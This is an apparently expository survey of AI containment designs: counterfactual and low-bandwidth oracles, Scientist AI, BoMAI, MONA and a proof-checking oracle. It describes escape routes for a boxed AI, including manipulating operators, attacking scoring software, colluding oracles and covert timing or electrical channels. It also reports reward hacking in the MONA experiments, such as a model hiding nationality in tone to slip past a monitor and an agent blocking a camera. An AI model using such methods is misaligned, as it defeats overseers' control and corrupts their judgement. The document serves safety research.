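In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined various ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties with even this narrow role. Even in a perfect box, an oracle might feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its operator, or give answers that change the world in small ways and eventually lead to its release.

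*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a simple model of the problem. An oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one, called *e*, leads to the oracle's release. Release brings the highest reward, so any oracle capable enough to recognise *e* will choose it.

The model doesn't specify what *e* contains, so it could be a very persuasive argument or a useful design with a hidden flaw. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that nobody knows how easily an oracle could manipulate people, so they assume the worst and look for designs that would still be safe. Because a design that is safe when such a message exists is also safe when none does, they don't need to settle what the AI-box experiment proves.

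### The counterfactual oracle

If operators deleted every answer unread, the oracle would gain nothing by choosing *e*, but nobody would learn anything from its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* keeps this safety while letting people read nearly all the answers.

Suppose somebody asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle outputs a number o. A random process then decides whether to erase the answer, with a small probability that it will. If it doesn't, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is shut down, and only then do the operators read o. If it does, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores the number, waits three months, looks up the price in a source chosen beforehand, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The reward is

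R = I_E · S(F, o)

where E is the event that the answer is erased, I_E is 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a scoring rule. The rule has to be *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the expected value of F (the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities). A common choice is the squared error with a minus sign, S = −(F − o)².

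Writing 𝔼 for expected value and a vertical bar for "given that", the oracle's expected reward is

𝔼[R] = Pr(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E]

because the cases without erasure contribute nothing. With the squared-error rule, the last factor equals

−Var(F | E) − (o − 𝔼[F | E])²

The first term measures how unpredictable F is when nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't change F, so the oracle can't change this term. It can reduce only the second term, which is zero when it answers o = 𝔼[F | E], the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

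The system no longer gains by choosing *e*, because its reward is already fixed at zero whenever people read the answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes this as switching between a "read mode" and a "reward mode", so that the system never has both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so.

The oracle must also be unable to predict or influence the erasures. If it could predict that people would read a particular answer, every possible answer would score zero and it would have no reason to be accurate. The squared-error rule never gives a score above zero, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would do better by preventing them. The argument also holds only if the system gives no weight to anything after its episode ends. Otherwise, it might still value being released later.

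### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, a company would earn a profit of 6 if the oracle published nothing. Investors and customers react to a published forecast, so the actual profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the oracle publishes 6, the company earns

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The counterfactual oracle should still answer 6, because its reward depends on the profit when nobody sees the forecast. The same formula gives the result of publishing other numbers.

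| Published forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 11.4 |

Only a forecast of 10.5 comes true once people have read it, so an oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would learn to publish that number, and would raise the company's profit by doing so. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a more harmful example. A trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless within a week. The prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system receives full reward for its accuracy.

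The forecast with the best expected score may not be honest. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes that forecast from a *fixed point*, a forecast that matches what the forecaster believes given that it has made it. Suppose that publishing a probability p of a bank run makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The only fixed point is 50%, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 0% makes the chance of a run 20%, and a forecast of 100% makes it 80%, so both have an expected squared error of only 0.2. A system scored on its published forecasts would therefore do best by claiming a certainty it doesn't have, and it would score equally well whether its forecast calmed depositors or started a panic.

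Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when no forecast was published. The network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased before anyone read it. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because each company then earned 30% more than the network had predicted. This confirms that the reward trains the network to predict what profits would be if no forecast were published. It provides little evidence about whether a capable oracle would avoid manipulating its readers, because this network could only output a number for each company.

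An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer gives the wrong number to an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn, but it may give the right answer to someone asking about a danger. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to turn out false. If it predicts that a dam will fail if nobody reads the warning, engineers can read the warning and repair the dam.

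### What erasures cost

The oracle learns to answer well only if the automatic system can score its erased answers. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody who has not seen the oracle's answer must test the treatment after an erasure and record the result. Some questions would take far too long to score. Everitt and colleagues give the example of how best to secure a healthy climate in 100 years, where the operators would have to follow the advice for a century before scoring it. They describe *debate* as an alternative, in which two systems argue for different answers and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. Debate removes the wait but rewards persuasion, which the counterfactual oracle was designed to avoid.

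After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to another oracle. If the first oracle predicted that they would, its answer would describe what happens when people read the second oracle's answer, instead of what happens without any oracle's influence.

They can start a new oracle immediately after an ordinary answer, but after an erasure they have to wait for the score. Suppose they ask one question a day about share prices three months ahead and erase 1% of the answers. On average they could use the system for about 100 days and would then wait 90, so it would be unavailable nearly half the time and would receive about two scores a year. Erasing 0.1% of the answers would make it available 92% of the time but supply only one score every three years. Asking many questions at once helps a lot, because one erasure can cover all of them and their scores add up.

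The scoring software also has to read the erased answer, so the answer could attack it. One of GenProg's candidate programs disabled its own test, probably by accident. An oracle has little scope for such an attack if it must answer with a number in a fixed format, but much more if it can answer in free text. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate the scoring system, and their argument fails if it can.

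Everitt and colleagues explain the design with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark a system's decisions and rewards. For an ordinary share-price forecaster, arrows lead from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward, so the system could raise its reward by changing the world. The diagram for a counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does, and the reward depends only on the second. The diagram makes this assumption easy to see but can't confirm it, because a bug that let the answer alter its own score would be an arrow that the designers had left out.

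*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which the erasures happen only in the *planning world*, the model that the system uses to work out its answer. The system calculates the best answer as if nobody would read it, but the operators read every answer and never have to wait. This avoids most of the practical drawbacks of real erasures. However, the designers have to control how the system calculates its answers, and its model has to be right about a world where nobody reads them, without the direct evidence that real erasures would provide.

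### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets the operators read every answer but makes *e* unavailable. The oracle has to choose from a fixed list of answers that the operators consider safe, which in the extreme case is just "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. It is unclear how they could make that estimate reliably, especially if, as Schroeder de Witt argues, a single well-chosen bit can do serious harm.

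For example, the list might contain companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which company's shares will perform best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst.

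This oracle is rewarded after people have read its answer, so self-fulfilling forecasts are possible again. If it names a small company and enough investors buy the shares, their buying may make the answer correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions are ones where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. A question about next week's weather is safe in this respect, but the operators may find it hard to tell how strongly a market will react to a forecast.

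People can judge a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so it can handle questions that no software could score. If the operators want to know which research project on a list to fund, they can fund the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this judgement to be entirely subjective. But this gives the oracle a reason to favour projects that impress the judges, which may not be the best ones.

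The oracle must also maximize reward for only the current question. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Boxed Myopic AI, a related design, applies the same limit to long interactions in a sealed room.

Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has only 32 possible messages, all of them safe. Put together, however, they can form any of

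32 × 32 = 1,024

messages, and the operators' confidence extended only to the halves. If one of the combined messages is *e*, each oracle can supply half of it.

This is safe if the operators can check the first half of the answer, reward the oracle that wrote it and shut that oracle down before they start the other. If they can only check the whole answer, both rewards are still undecided when the dangerous message is complete, so both oracles gain by releasing themselves. The oracles would have to settle on the same message without discussing it, which seems more plausible if they are copies of one model.

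Counterfactual oracles might also collude. While one oracle's erased answer waits for its score, another's published answer could persuade people to change that score. The second oracle would gain nothing from this, so it is a concern mainly if training gave that oracle credit for the first one's reward. A laboratory can prevent this among its own oracles by waiting for each score before starting another oracle, but it can't stop another laboratory from running a copy of the same model.

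### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs start with a system that would escape if it could. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators instead want to train a system that has no preferences about the world, which they call *Scientist AI* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). Its world model generates competing theories about what caused the observed data and gives each a probability. Another part uses these theories to answer questions. They hope Scientist AI could speed up research and also act as a guardrail, estimating whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if so.

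They accept that even an oracle can influence the world, and that a system trained for long-term accuracy might have reason to make the world more predictable. Their design therefore uses a fixed set of training data and keeps no memory between questions. People can also ask the system what would happen if its output were deleted, which puts Armstrong and O'Rourke's idea in the form of a question.

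When a question asks for the probability of A given B, B has to be possible. This probability equals the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B. If the system's data rule out B, it becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. A hidden goal could then determine the answer without being penalised in training. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail reject questions where B is impossible, and perhaps those where B is extremely unlikely.

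The most detailed version of the proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps lead. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) focuses on one component, the *Predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Before training, software classifies measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and most other text only as records of what somebody wrote. The Predictor then learns to explain why people make certain claims, rather than to make those claims itself. This is meant to keep it from picking up human drives, such as self-preservation, by imitation.

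The most important rule for training is *consequence-invariance*, which means that nothing in the training process may reward or select a Predictor because of what its published answers cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the reason with a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who could guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. A Predictor trained only to match fixed data gains nothing from that kind of influence. Under this rule, developers couldn't even use the natural method of choosing between two saved versions of the Predictor by checking which one's forecasts did better after publication.

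The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. The software around it can ask what would happen if it published a particular number q, and look for a number that remains correct after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate, y is the statement being assessed, x is the background information, and "do" means that the software sets the published answer to q. In the company example, Scientist AI would give 10.5 under this condition, which estimates what will happen now that investors have read the forecast. The counterfactual oracle would give 6, which estimates what would have happened without the forecast.

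When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, several different forecasts may each prove accurate if announced. For example, a bank might survive after a reassuring forecast but fail after an alarming one. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to the surrounding software, which has to use explicit criteria that people can inspect. This is better than letting a neural network choose for reasons nobody can see, but whoever writes the criteria still decides which outcome the forecast will bring about.

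The same software would act as a guardrail on the Predictor's answers. It would compare the Predictor's estimates of how likely harm is if the answer is released and if nothing is released, and withhold the answer if the difference is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working but estimates a 30% chance that revealing this would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds the prediction.

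### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. In simplified notation,

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C · R

They group possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. For instance, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

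They argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated false reassurances, or very large errors, and random mistakes would rarely produce these. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm. Both claims are plausible, but the paper supports them with informal arguments and doesn't measure either number for a real system. C could be large by accident, for example if the abilities that help a network predict how people deceive each other also help it deceive.

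Bengio and colleagues recognise that a goal-directed process might arise inside the network and distort its answers about safety. They expect such a process either to show up in the Predictor's written explanations or to make its predictions measurably worse. Checking for these signs should work well against frequent deception, but if the Predictor gave false answers only to a few rare questions, the drop in its overall accuracy might be hard to detect.

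According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, though the announcement adds that the argument rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee. The argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Important parts of the design also haven't been built yet. The paper lists what the data-sorting software must achieve but provides no finished algorithm. The full design would also train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model, which developers may be reluctant to pay for.

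A Predictor without goals could still be part of an agent. If a program asks it which of a thousand plans is most likely to succeed and then carries out that plan, the program and the Predictor together pursue a goal, as narrow services can when somebody connects them in a loop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking for plans could bring back the risks they wanted to avoid. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one safeguard among several. In its example, an AI agent proposes a software patch, and a separate layer checks the Predictor's forecasts against preset safety limits before allowing the patch. The paper combines this check with independent verification, which could catch some of the Predictor's mistakes.

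The 2026 proof applies to a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether its guarantee holds when several interact. A company that used one Predictor to answer questions and a copy to approve the answers would need to know whether it does, because both could make the same errors.

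## Boxed Myopic AI: removing the reason to leave

An oracle gives one answer and stops, but some tasks need a longer exchange. Someone planning research with an AI system, for instance, will want to raise objections and ask for changes. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a system designed for such exchanges, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). An agent is *myopic* if it chooses actions only for the reward of the current episode or step, and BoMAI considers only the current episode's reward.

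BoMAI is a *reinforcement learner*, meaning it learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Bostrom's argument about instrumental incentives implies that a very capable reinforcement learner would have reason to seize control of whatever supplies its reward. Cohen and colleagues tried to make such control useless to the agent, so that it would stay harmless even if it knew how to escape.

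### The room and the door

BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with the operator. The agent acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of these steps. When the operator presses a button to open the room's only door, the computer ends the episode by entering a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door unlocks. The door locks again when an operator returns and starts the next episode.

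The operator is there to judge the work, not to guard the system. A program could supply the rewards for simple tasks, but a person has to judge whether an argument is good. Unlike the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment, this operator may open the door at any time.

The argument for safety is that BoMAI chooses actions only to raise the current episode's reward, and nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens. By then all of that episode's rewards are settled, so nothing that happens outside can raise them.

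Suppose an episode has three steps and a good answer earns a reward of 0.8. The agent could also persuade the operator to leave after the first step and carry out a plan that gives the agent control of its own rewards. It would then receive 1 in each of 1,000 later steps, instead of 0.8 for continuing to answer well.

| What the agent counts | Answer well | Get the door opened after one step |
|---|---|---|
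| This episode only | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 0.8 + 0 + 0 = 0.8 |
| This episode and 1,000 later steps | 2.4 + 800 = 802.4 | 0.8 + 1,000 = 1,000.8 |

An agent that counts the later steps chooses the door, but BoMAI stays. A more capable agent would be more likely to carry out the plan, but the first row would not change, because success adds nothing to the 0.8.

Unlike AlphaZero, BoMAI can represent the world outside its task, and Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced version to infer that this world exists without observing it. Its confinement depends on what it is rewarded for, so it can still seek power inside the room, including over the operator.

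### How BoMAI learns

BoMAI considers a huge collection of *world-models*, programs that predict what the operator will type and what reward will follow each action. It gives each one a starting probability, called its *prior*, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. At the start of each episode, it uses the most probable model to find the course of action with the highest expected total reward for that episode.

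A learner also has to try things whose results it doesn't know, which could be disastrous for a powerful agent. In BoMAI, a human mentor chooses the actions in exploratory episodes. The probability of such an episode is

p = min(1, η · IG)

where IG is the amount of information that the agent expects to gain from watching the mentor and η is a constant. There is only a limited amount to learn, so the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite, and the mentor's share of the work shrinks towards nothing.

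Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually does at least as well as the mentor. If V_B(i) and V_h(i) are the expected rewards in episode i under BoMAI and under the mentor, then with probability 1

lim inf (V_B(i) − V_h(i)) ≥ 0 as i → ∞

For any given margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. The proof assumes that BoMAI's world-models include the true one and that its models of the mentor include one that matches how the mentor acts. Cohen and colleagues call this performance human-level intelligence because the result holds for any task the operator can reward. They expect BoMAI to do far better than people, since nobody learns everything their observations could teach them, but they don't prove this.

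### The reward in the computer's memory

The safety argument assumes that the rewards are fixed once the door opens. Cohen and colleagues noticed that somebody could still change them later, because they are numbers in a computer's memory.

One world-model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models make identical predictions about everything the agent has seen. But an agent that plans with the second model has a reason to affect the outside world. It might trick the operator into later starting a process outside the room that eventually overwrites the stored reward with a higher number.

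More experience doesn't help to separate these models, because evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they predict it differently. The odds stay at their prior values, so the designers have to favour the harmless model from the start.

They do this by penalising memory use. Each world-model has two working memories. One is unlimited, but the model can use it only between episodes. The other has ℓ cells and is the only one available while an episode is running. The prior of a world-model ν is then proportional to

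β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

A model in which the operator's typing determines the reward can leave the outside world unchanged during an episode and update it afterwards, when memory use doesn't lower the model's prior. If later tampering determines the reward instead, the model has to compute what will happen outside before it can predict the reward, which takes memory cells that do lower its prior. If this takes ten extra cells, the prior falls by a factor of 1,024 when β is 0.5 and ten billion when β is 0.1.

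Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, closed a loophole in this rule. A program can also store information in its internal state, and doubling the number of possible states is equivalent to adding one cell. They therefore measure a model's memory as

Space(ν) = ℓ + log₂ S

where S is the number of internal states, and apply the penalty to this total.

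### The safety theorem and its assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. An agent that plans with a benign model sees no benefit in changing the outside world. The theorem needs one further assumption, the *Space Requirements Assumption*. Let μ be a perfectly accurate world-model. For small enough ε, every world-model ν satisfies

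ν is accurate to within ε and not benign ⟹ Space(ν) > Space(μ)

A very accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during episodes than the true model does. The reasoning is that any accurate model has to keep track of the room, and also keeping track of the outside world should take extra space.

The eventual benignity theorem is then

lim (β → 0) Pr(from some episode on, BoMAI's world-model is always benign) = 1

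The proof uses the assumption that an accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than μ. After enough episodes, the most probable model is accurate to within ε. If β is small enough, that model also almost certainly ends up using no more memory than μ, so it must be benign.

To see whether the assumption is plausible, Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple control tasks for learning programs. For each of ten tasks, they found the smallest neural network among the entries that scored above the median, measuring size by the width of the network's widest layer. They compared this width with the number of values needed to describe the task's state. Tasks with more values generally had wider networks. The width was 8 for a pendulum described by 3 values and 1,600 for a difficult walking task described by 24.

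This is weak evidence. The easier version of the walking task also has 24 numbers, but its network had a width of only 400, so difficulty matters as well as size. The programmer behind a leaderboard entry may also have used a far larger network than the task required. Cohen and colleagues offer the comparison mainly to show that the assumption is testable. As a next step, they suggest comparing a task with a larger one that contains it, because BoMAI's assumption is about a room and a world that contains it.

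The room also contains an operator who knows a great deal about the outside world. To predict what the operator will type, a model may already have to represent much of that knowledge, and it might reuse it to predict outside events with little or no extra memory. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a forum post that offered cash prizes for criticism of an early draft, lists a similar point by David Krueger among the winners. Even one extra memory cell would be enough for the theorem, since the designers can make β as small as they like, but nobody has shown that a model reusing this knowledge would always need one.

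### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee holds only eventually, and Cohen and colleagues don't estimate how many episodes that takes. One bad episode before then could be disastrous. They argue informally that the agent would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, especially if the mentor demonstrated this, and long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This seems plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. A harsher memory penalty may also increase the number of episodes needed, because it lowers the prior of the true model as well as those of the dangerous ones, so the agent needs more evidence to adopt the true model.

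The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that a result about the limit doesn't need any special treatment of memory. Whenever a wrong model led the agent to tamper, the model's predictions would fail and the model would lose probability, so the agent could make this mistake only finitely many times. Cohen replied that the aim was a proof of safety that didn't rely on the agent trying dangerous actions first, which is a good reason to keep the penalty. Christiano also suspected that many other things could cause the same trouble, and Cohen admitted that it had taken months to notice the memory problem.

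Nobody can run BoMAI, because its collection of world-models has to include an accurate simulation of the entire world and it plans by comparing every possible sequence of actions. Christiano pointed out that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and bet that a group of that many people would do better. Cohen expected a practical version to use a more selective search, like AlphaZero's, and accepted that researchers would have to check whether each shortcut preserved the safety result.

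The room has to be sealed too, since any covert channel would let the agent affect the outside world before its rewards were settled. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a metal screen that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams and cannot touch the computer. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the structure. The researchers consider this setup much less dangerous for the operator than coal mining. The hardest channel to close is vibration through the inner box's solid support. They would dampen the vibration and then mask it with random noise. They think a large company could afford such a room, but a company that needed many operators working at once probably wouldn't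 build one for each.

### Answers that only have to please the operator

The operator gives the rewards before leaving, so BoMAI can learn only tasks that someone can judge from inside the room. It has an incentive to convince the operator, and its answers will be correct only as far as the operator can recognize errors. Wei Dai, another commenter on the draft, asked whether such an agent would manipulate the operator's mind if that brought the maximum reward, and nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

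Dai gave the example of an operator who describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, saying so sends them out of the room and reduces the remaining rewards to zero, so the agent does better by answering no. The rule that removes the agent's reason to escape also gives it a reason to keep the operator in the room. Cohen accepted that this limits the tasks BoMAI can do.

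Christiano thought the larger problem was competition. If other people have less restricted AI advisers, someone who gets answers that merely look good will soon fall behind. Cohen and colleagues reply that deception is "not a dangerous failure mode", because an unambitious agent gives its operators time to experiment. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators can ask in the next episode for the best argument against the new proposal, and gradually become better judges.

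The 2021 paper adds two versions meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents debate in the sealed room, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. In the other, the agent receives no reward from the operator's approval. After the conversation, the operator reads about a possible event and states a probability c that it will happen. The agent's score is

log c if the event happens, and log(1 − c) if it doesn't

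With natural logarithms, the agent scores about −0.11 if the operator assigns 90% probability to an event that then happens, and −0.69 if the operator assigns 50%. The agent therefore tries to make the operator a better forecaster. It predicts the later record of events with a model that ignores the agent's actions, so it expects no benefit from rigging the record, much like a counterfactual oracle. These versions address the gap between convincing and correct answers, but Cohen and colleagues have not tested either.

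An agent with no interest in the outside world has no reason to protect it. If BoMAI designs a cheap chemical process that will poison a river, it loses no reward unless the operator notices during the episode. Cohen and colleagues consider a more deliberate harm, in which the agent threatens outside damage to extort a high reward. They argue that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works against an open threat, but an operator who does nothing also can't use the agent's answers. For the chemical process, the remedy is for other people to check the design before anyone builds it.

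### MONA: a version that developers can train

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, applies a related idea to existing AI models. Its training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step t that maximises

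r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

r_I(t) + r_A(t)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. A first step that prepares some trick gets no credit when the trick later pays off, so training reinforces it only if the overseer already thought it was a good idea.

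Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and reward, but not later ones. It could therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. BoMAI has the same weakness over a whole episode, and MONA reduces it to one step without a sealed room.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. The reward for the tests depended on whether each was valid and correct, but not on whether together they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA used the normal sorting function. Across ten runs of each method,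 MONA earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. Then the model accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected, but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

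0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Ordinary training raised the model's score above 0.4, and the model almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants and to reject applicants with gloomy summaries. Switching the nationalities and changing nothing else made its score fall sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the switch did not affect its score. Five runs of each method gave the same pattern.

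The monitor in this experiment looked for mentions of nationality, so it missed the information the model passed through tone. Farquhar and colleagues advise against combining ordinary multi-step training with a reward from a monitor unless developers can tolerate this kind of hidden reasoning.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each step reduced the reward by 0.01 and an episode had at most 50 steps, so the second box always added more reward than the extra steps took away. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while MONA agents pushed in one box. In another test, training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed this behavior.

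Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, were inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents settled into competitive bidding under both methods, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent.

### What MONA costs, and where it fails

The overseer has to judge how promising an action looks without using its actual results. This rules out some convenient ways of automating approval, including letting the task play out and scoring the result. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that an untrained copy of the model made after reading the summary. The trained model learned to sway the copy through tone, and nationality again affected decisions.

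A less informed overseer also makes the agent less capable. In the grid experiment, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's judgements, and when the errors were large, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task. Even a good overseer limits what an agent can discover. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to produce a move as surprising to people as AlphaGo's move 37. The loss is smaller than it would be under pure imitation. They prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, an agent that maximises the MONA objective perfectly does at least as well as the expert.

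MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming experiment, a model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge. But a step that is safe for a weak agent may be long enough for a much stronger one to do serious harm.

Removing an incentive does not guarantee that the behaviour disappears. BoMAI maximises the current episode's reward by definition, but a trained neural network may pick up longer-term aims from other parts of its training. An agent could also take the first step of a trick by accident, because that step looked good on its own. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which planning one step ahead earns a total reward of 91 and planning two steps ahead earns −91, so a shorter horizon does not always mean less total reward.

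The researchers who proposed MONA did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually notice reward hacking and correct it before it did much damage. They made an exception for cases where a safety property was so important that developers could not accept even rare, disguised failures, and where developers had no monitor they trusted to catch them all.

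## An AI that may output only checked proofs

BoMAI and MONA both need a person to judge the system's work, so the system can gain by misleading that person. In mathematics, a fairly simple program can check the work instead. If the program reports only its verdict, nobody has to read anything the AI wrote.

Yudkowsky arrives at this design through an imaginary argument in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects to each version, and she responds by restricting the output further, until the AI can output almost nothing.

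### From a sealed room on the Moon to one bit

Bob first asks what Alice gives up by building an oracle instead of a *genie*, an AI system that carries out orders in the world. A genie might be able to stop other people's dangerous AI systems, but an oracle might do so only by explaining how to build a genie, which would be no safer. Restricting the system is therefore worthwhile only if it adds a lot of safety.

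Alice proposes sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob replies that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. She puts the system inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. He says it could manipulate the person reading the answers, and could infer a great deal from its own code even if nobody told it about people. She limits the answer to a few bits. He points out that the timing of the reply could also carry information, so she controls the timing.

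Bob then asks what anyone could do with a few bits. Alice says she would ask the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world safely past the danger from AI. An AI used this way is a low-bandwidth oracle, and Bob objects that nobody could trust its answer. A system with bad goals might choose the policy more likely to produce a hostile AI later, and he thinks it could coordinate with that future system without exchanging messages.

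In Alice's last version, people choose a mathematical statement in advance. The AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of modern mathematics, and sends its attempt to a checking program. The checker outputs 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, and then burning thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but considers the result useless.

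### How a program checks a proof

A *formal proof* includes every step, including the many that a proof in a journal leaves for expert readers to fill in. Each line either is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, one rule allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A then B". The checker only compares each line with the rules, so it can verify a proof that its users could never have found.

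Write V(T, π) for the checker's output when it receives the statement T and the proposed proof π. The checker is *sound* if

V(T, π) = 1 ⟹ T follows from the axioms

A sound checker never outputs 1 for a statement that has no proof, however clever the AI is. If a proof exists and the AI can find it, the AI can only submit it or withhold it, whereas an ordinary yes/no oracle can also lie.

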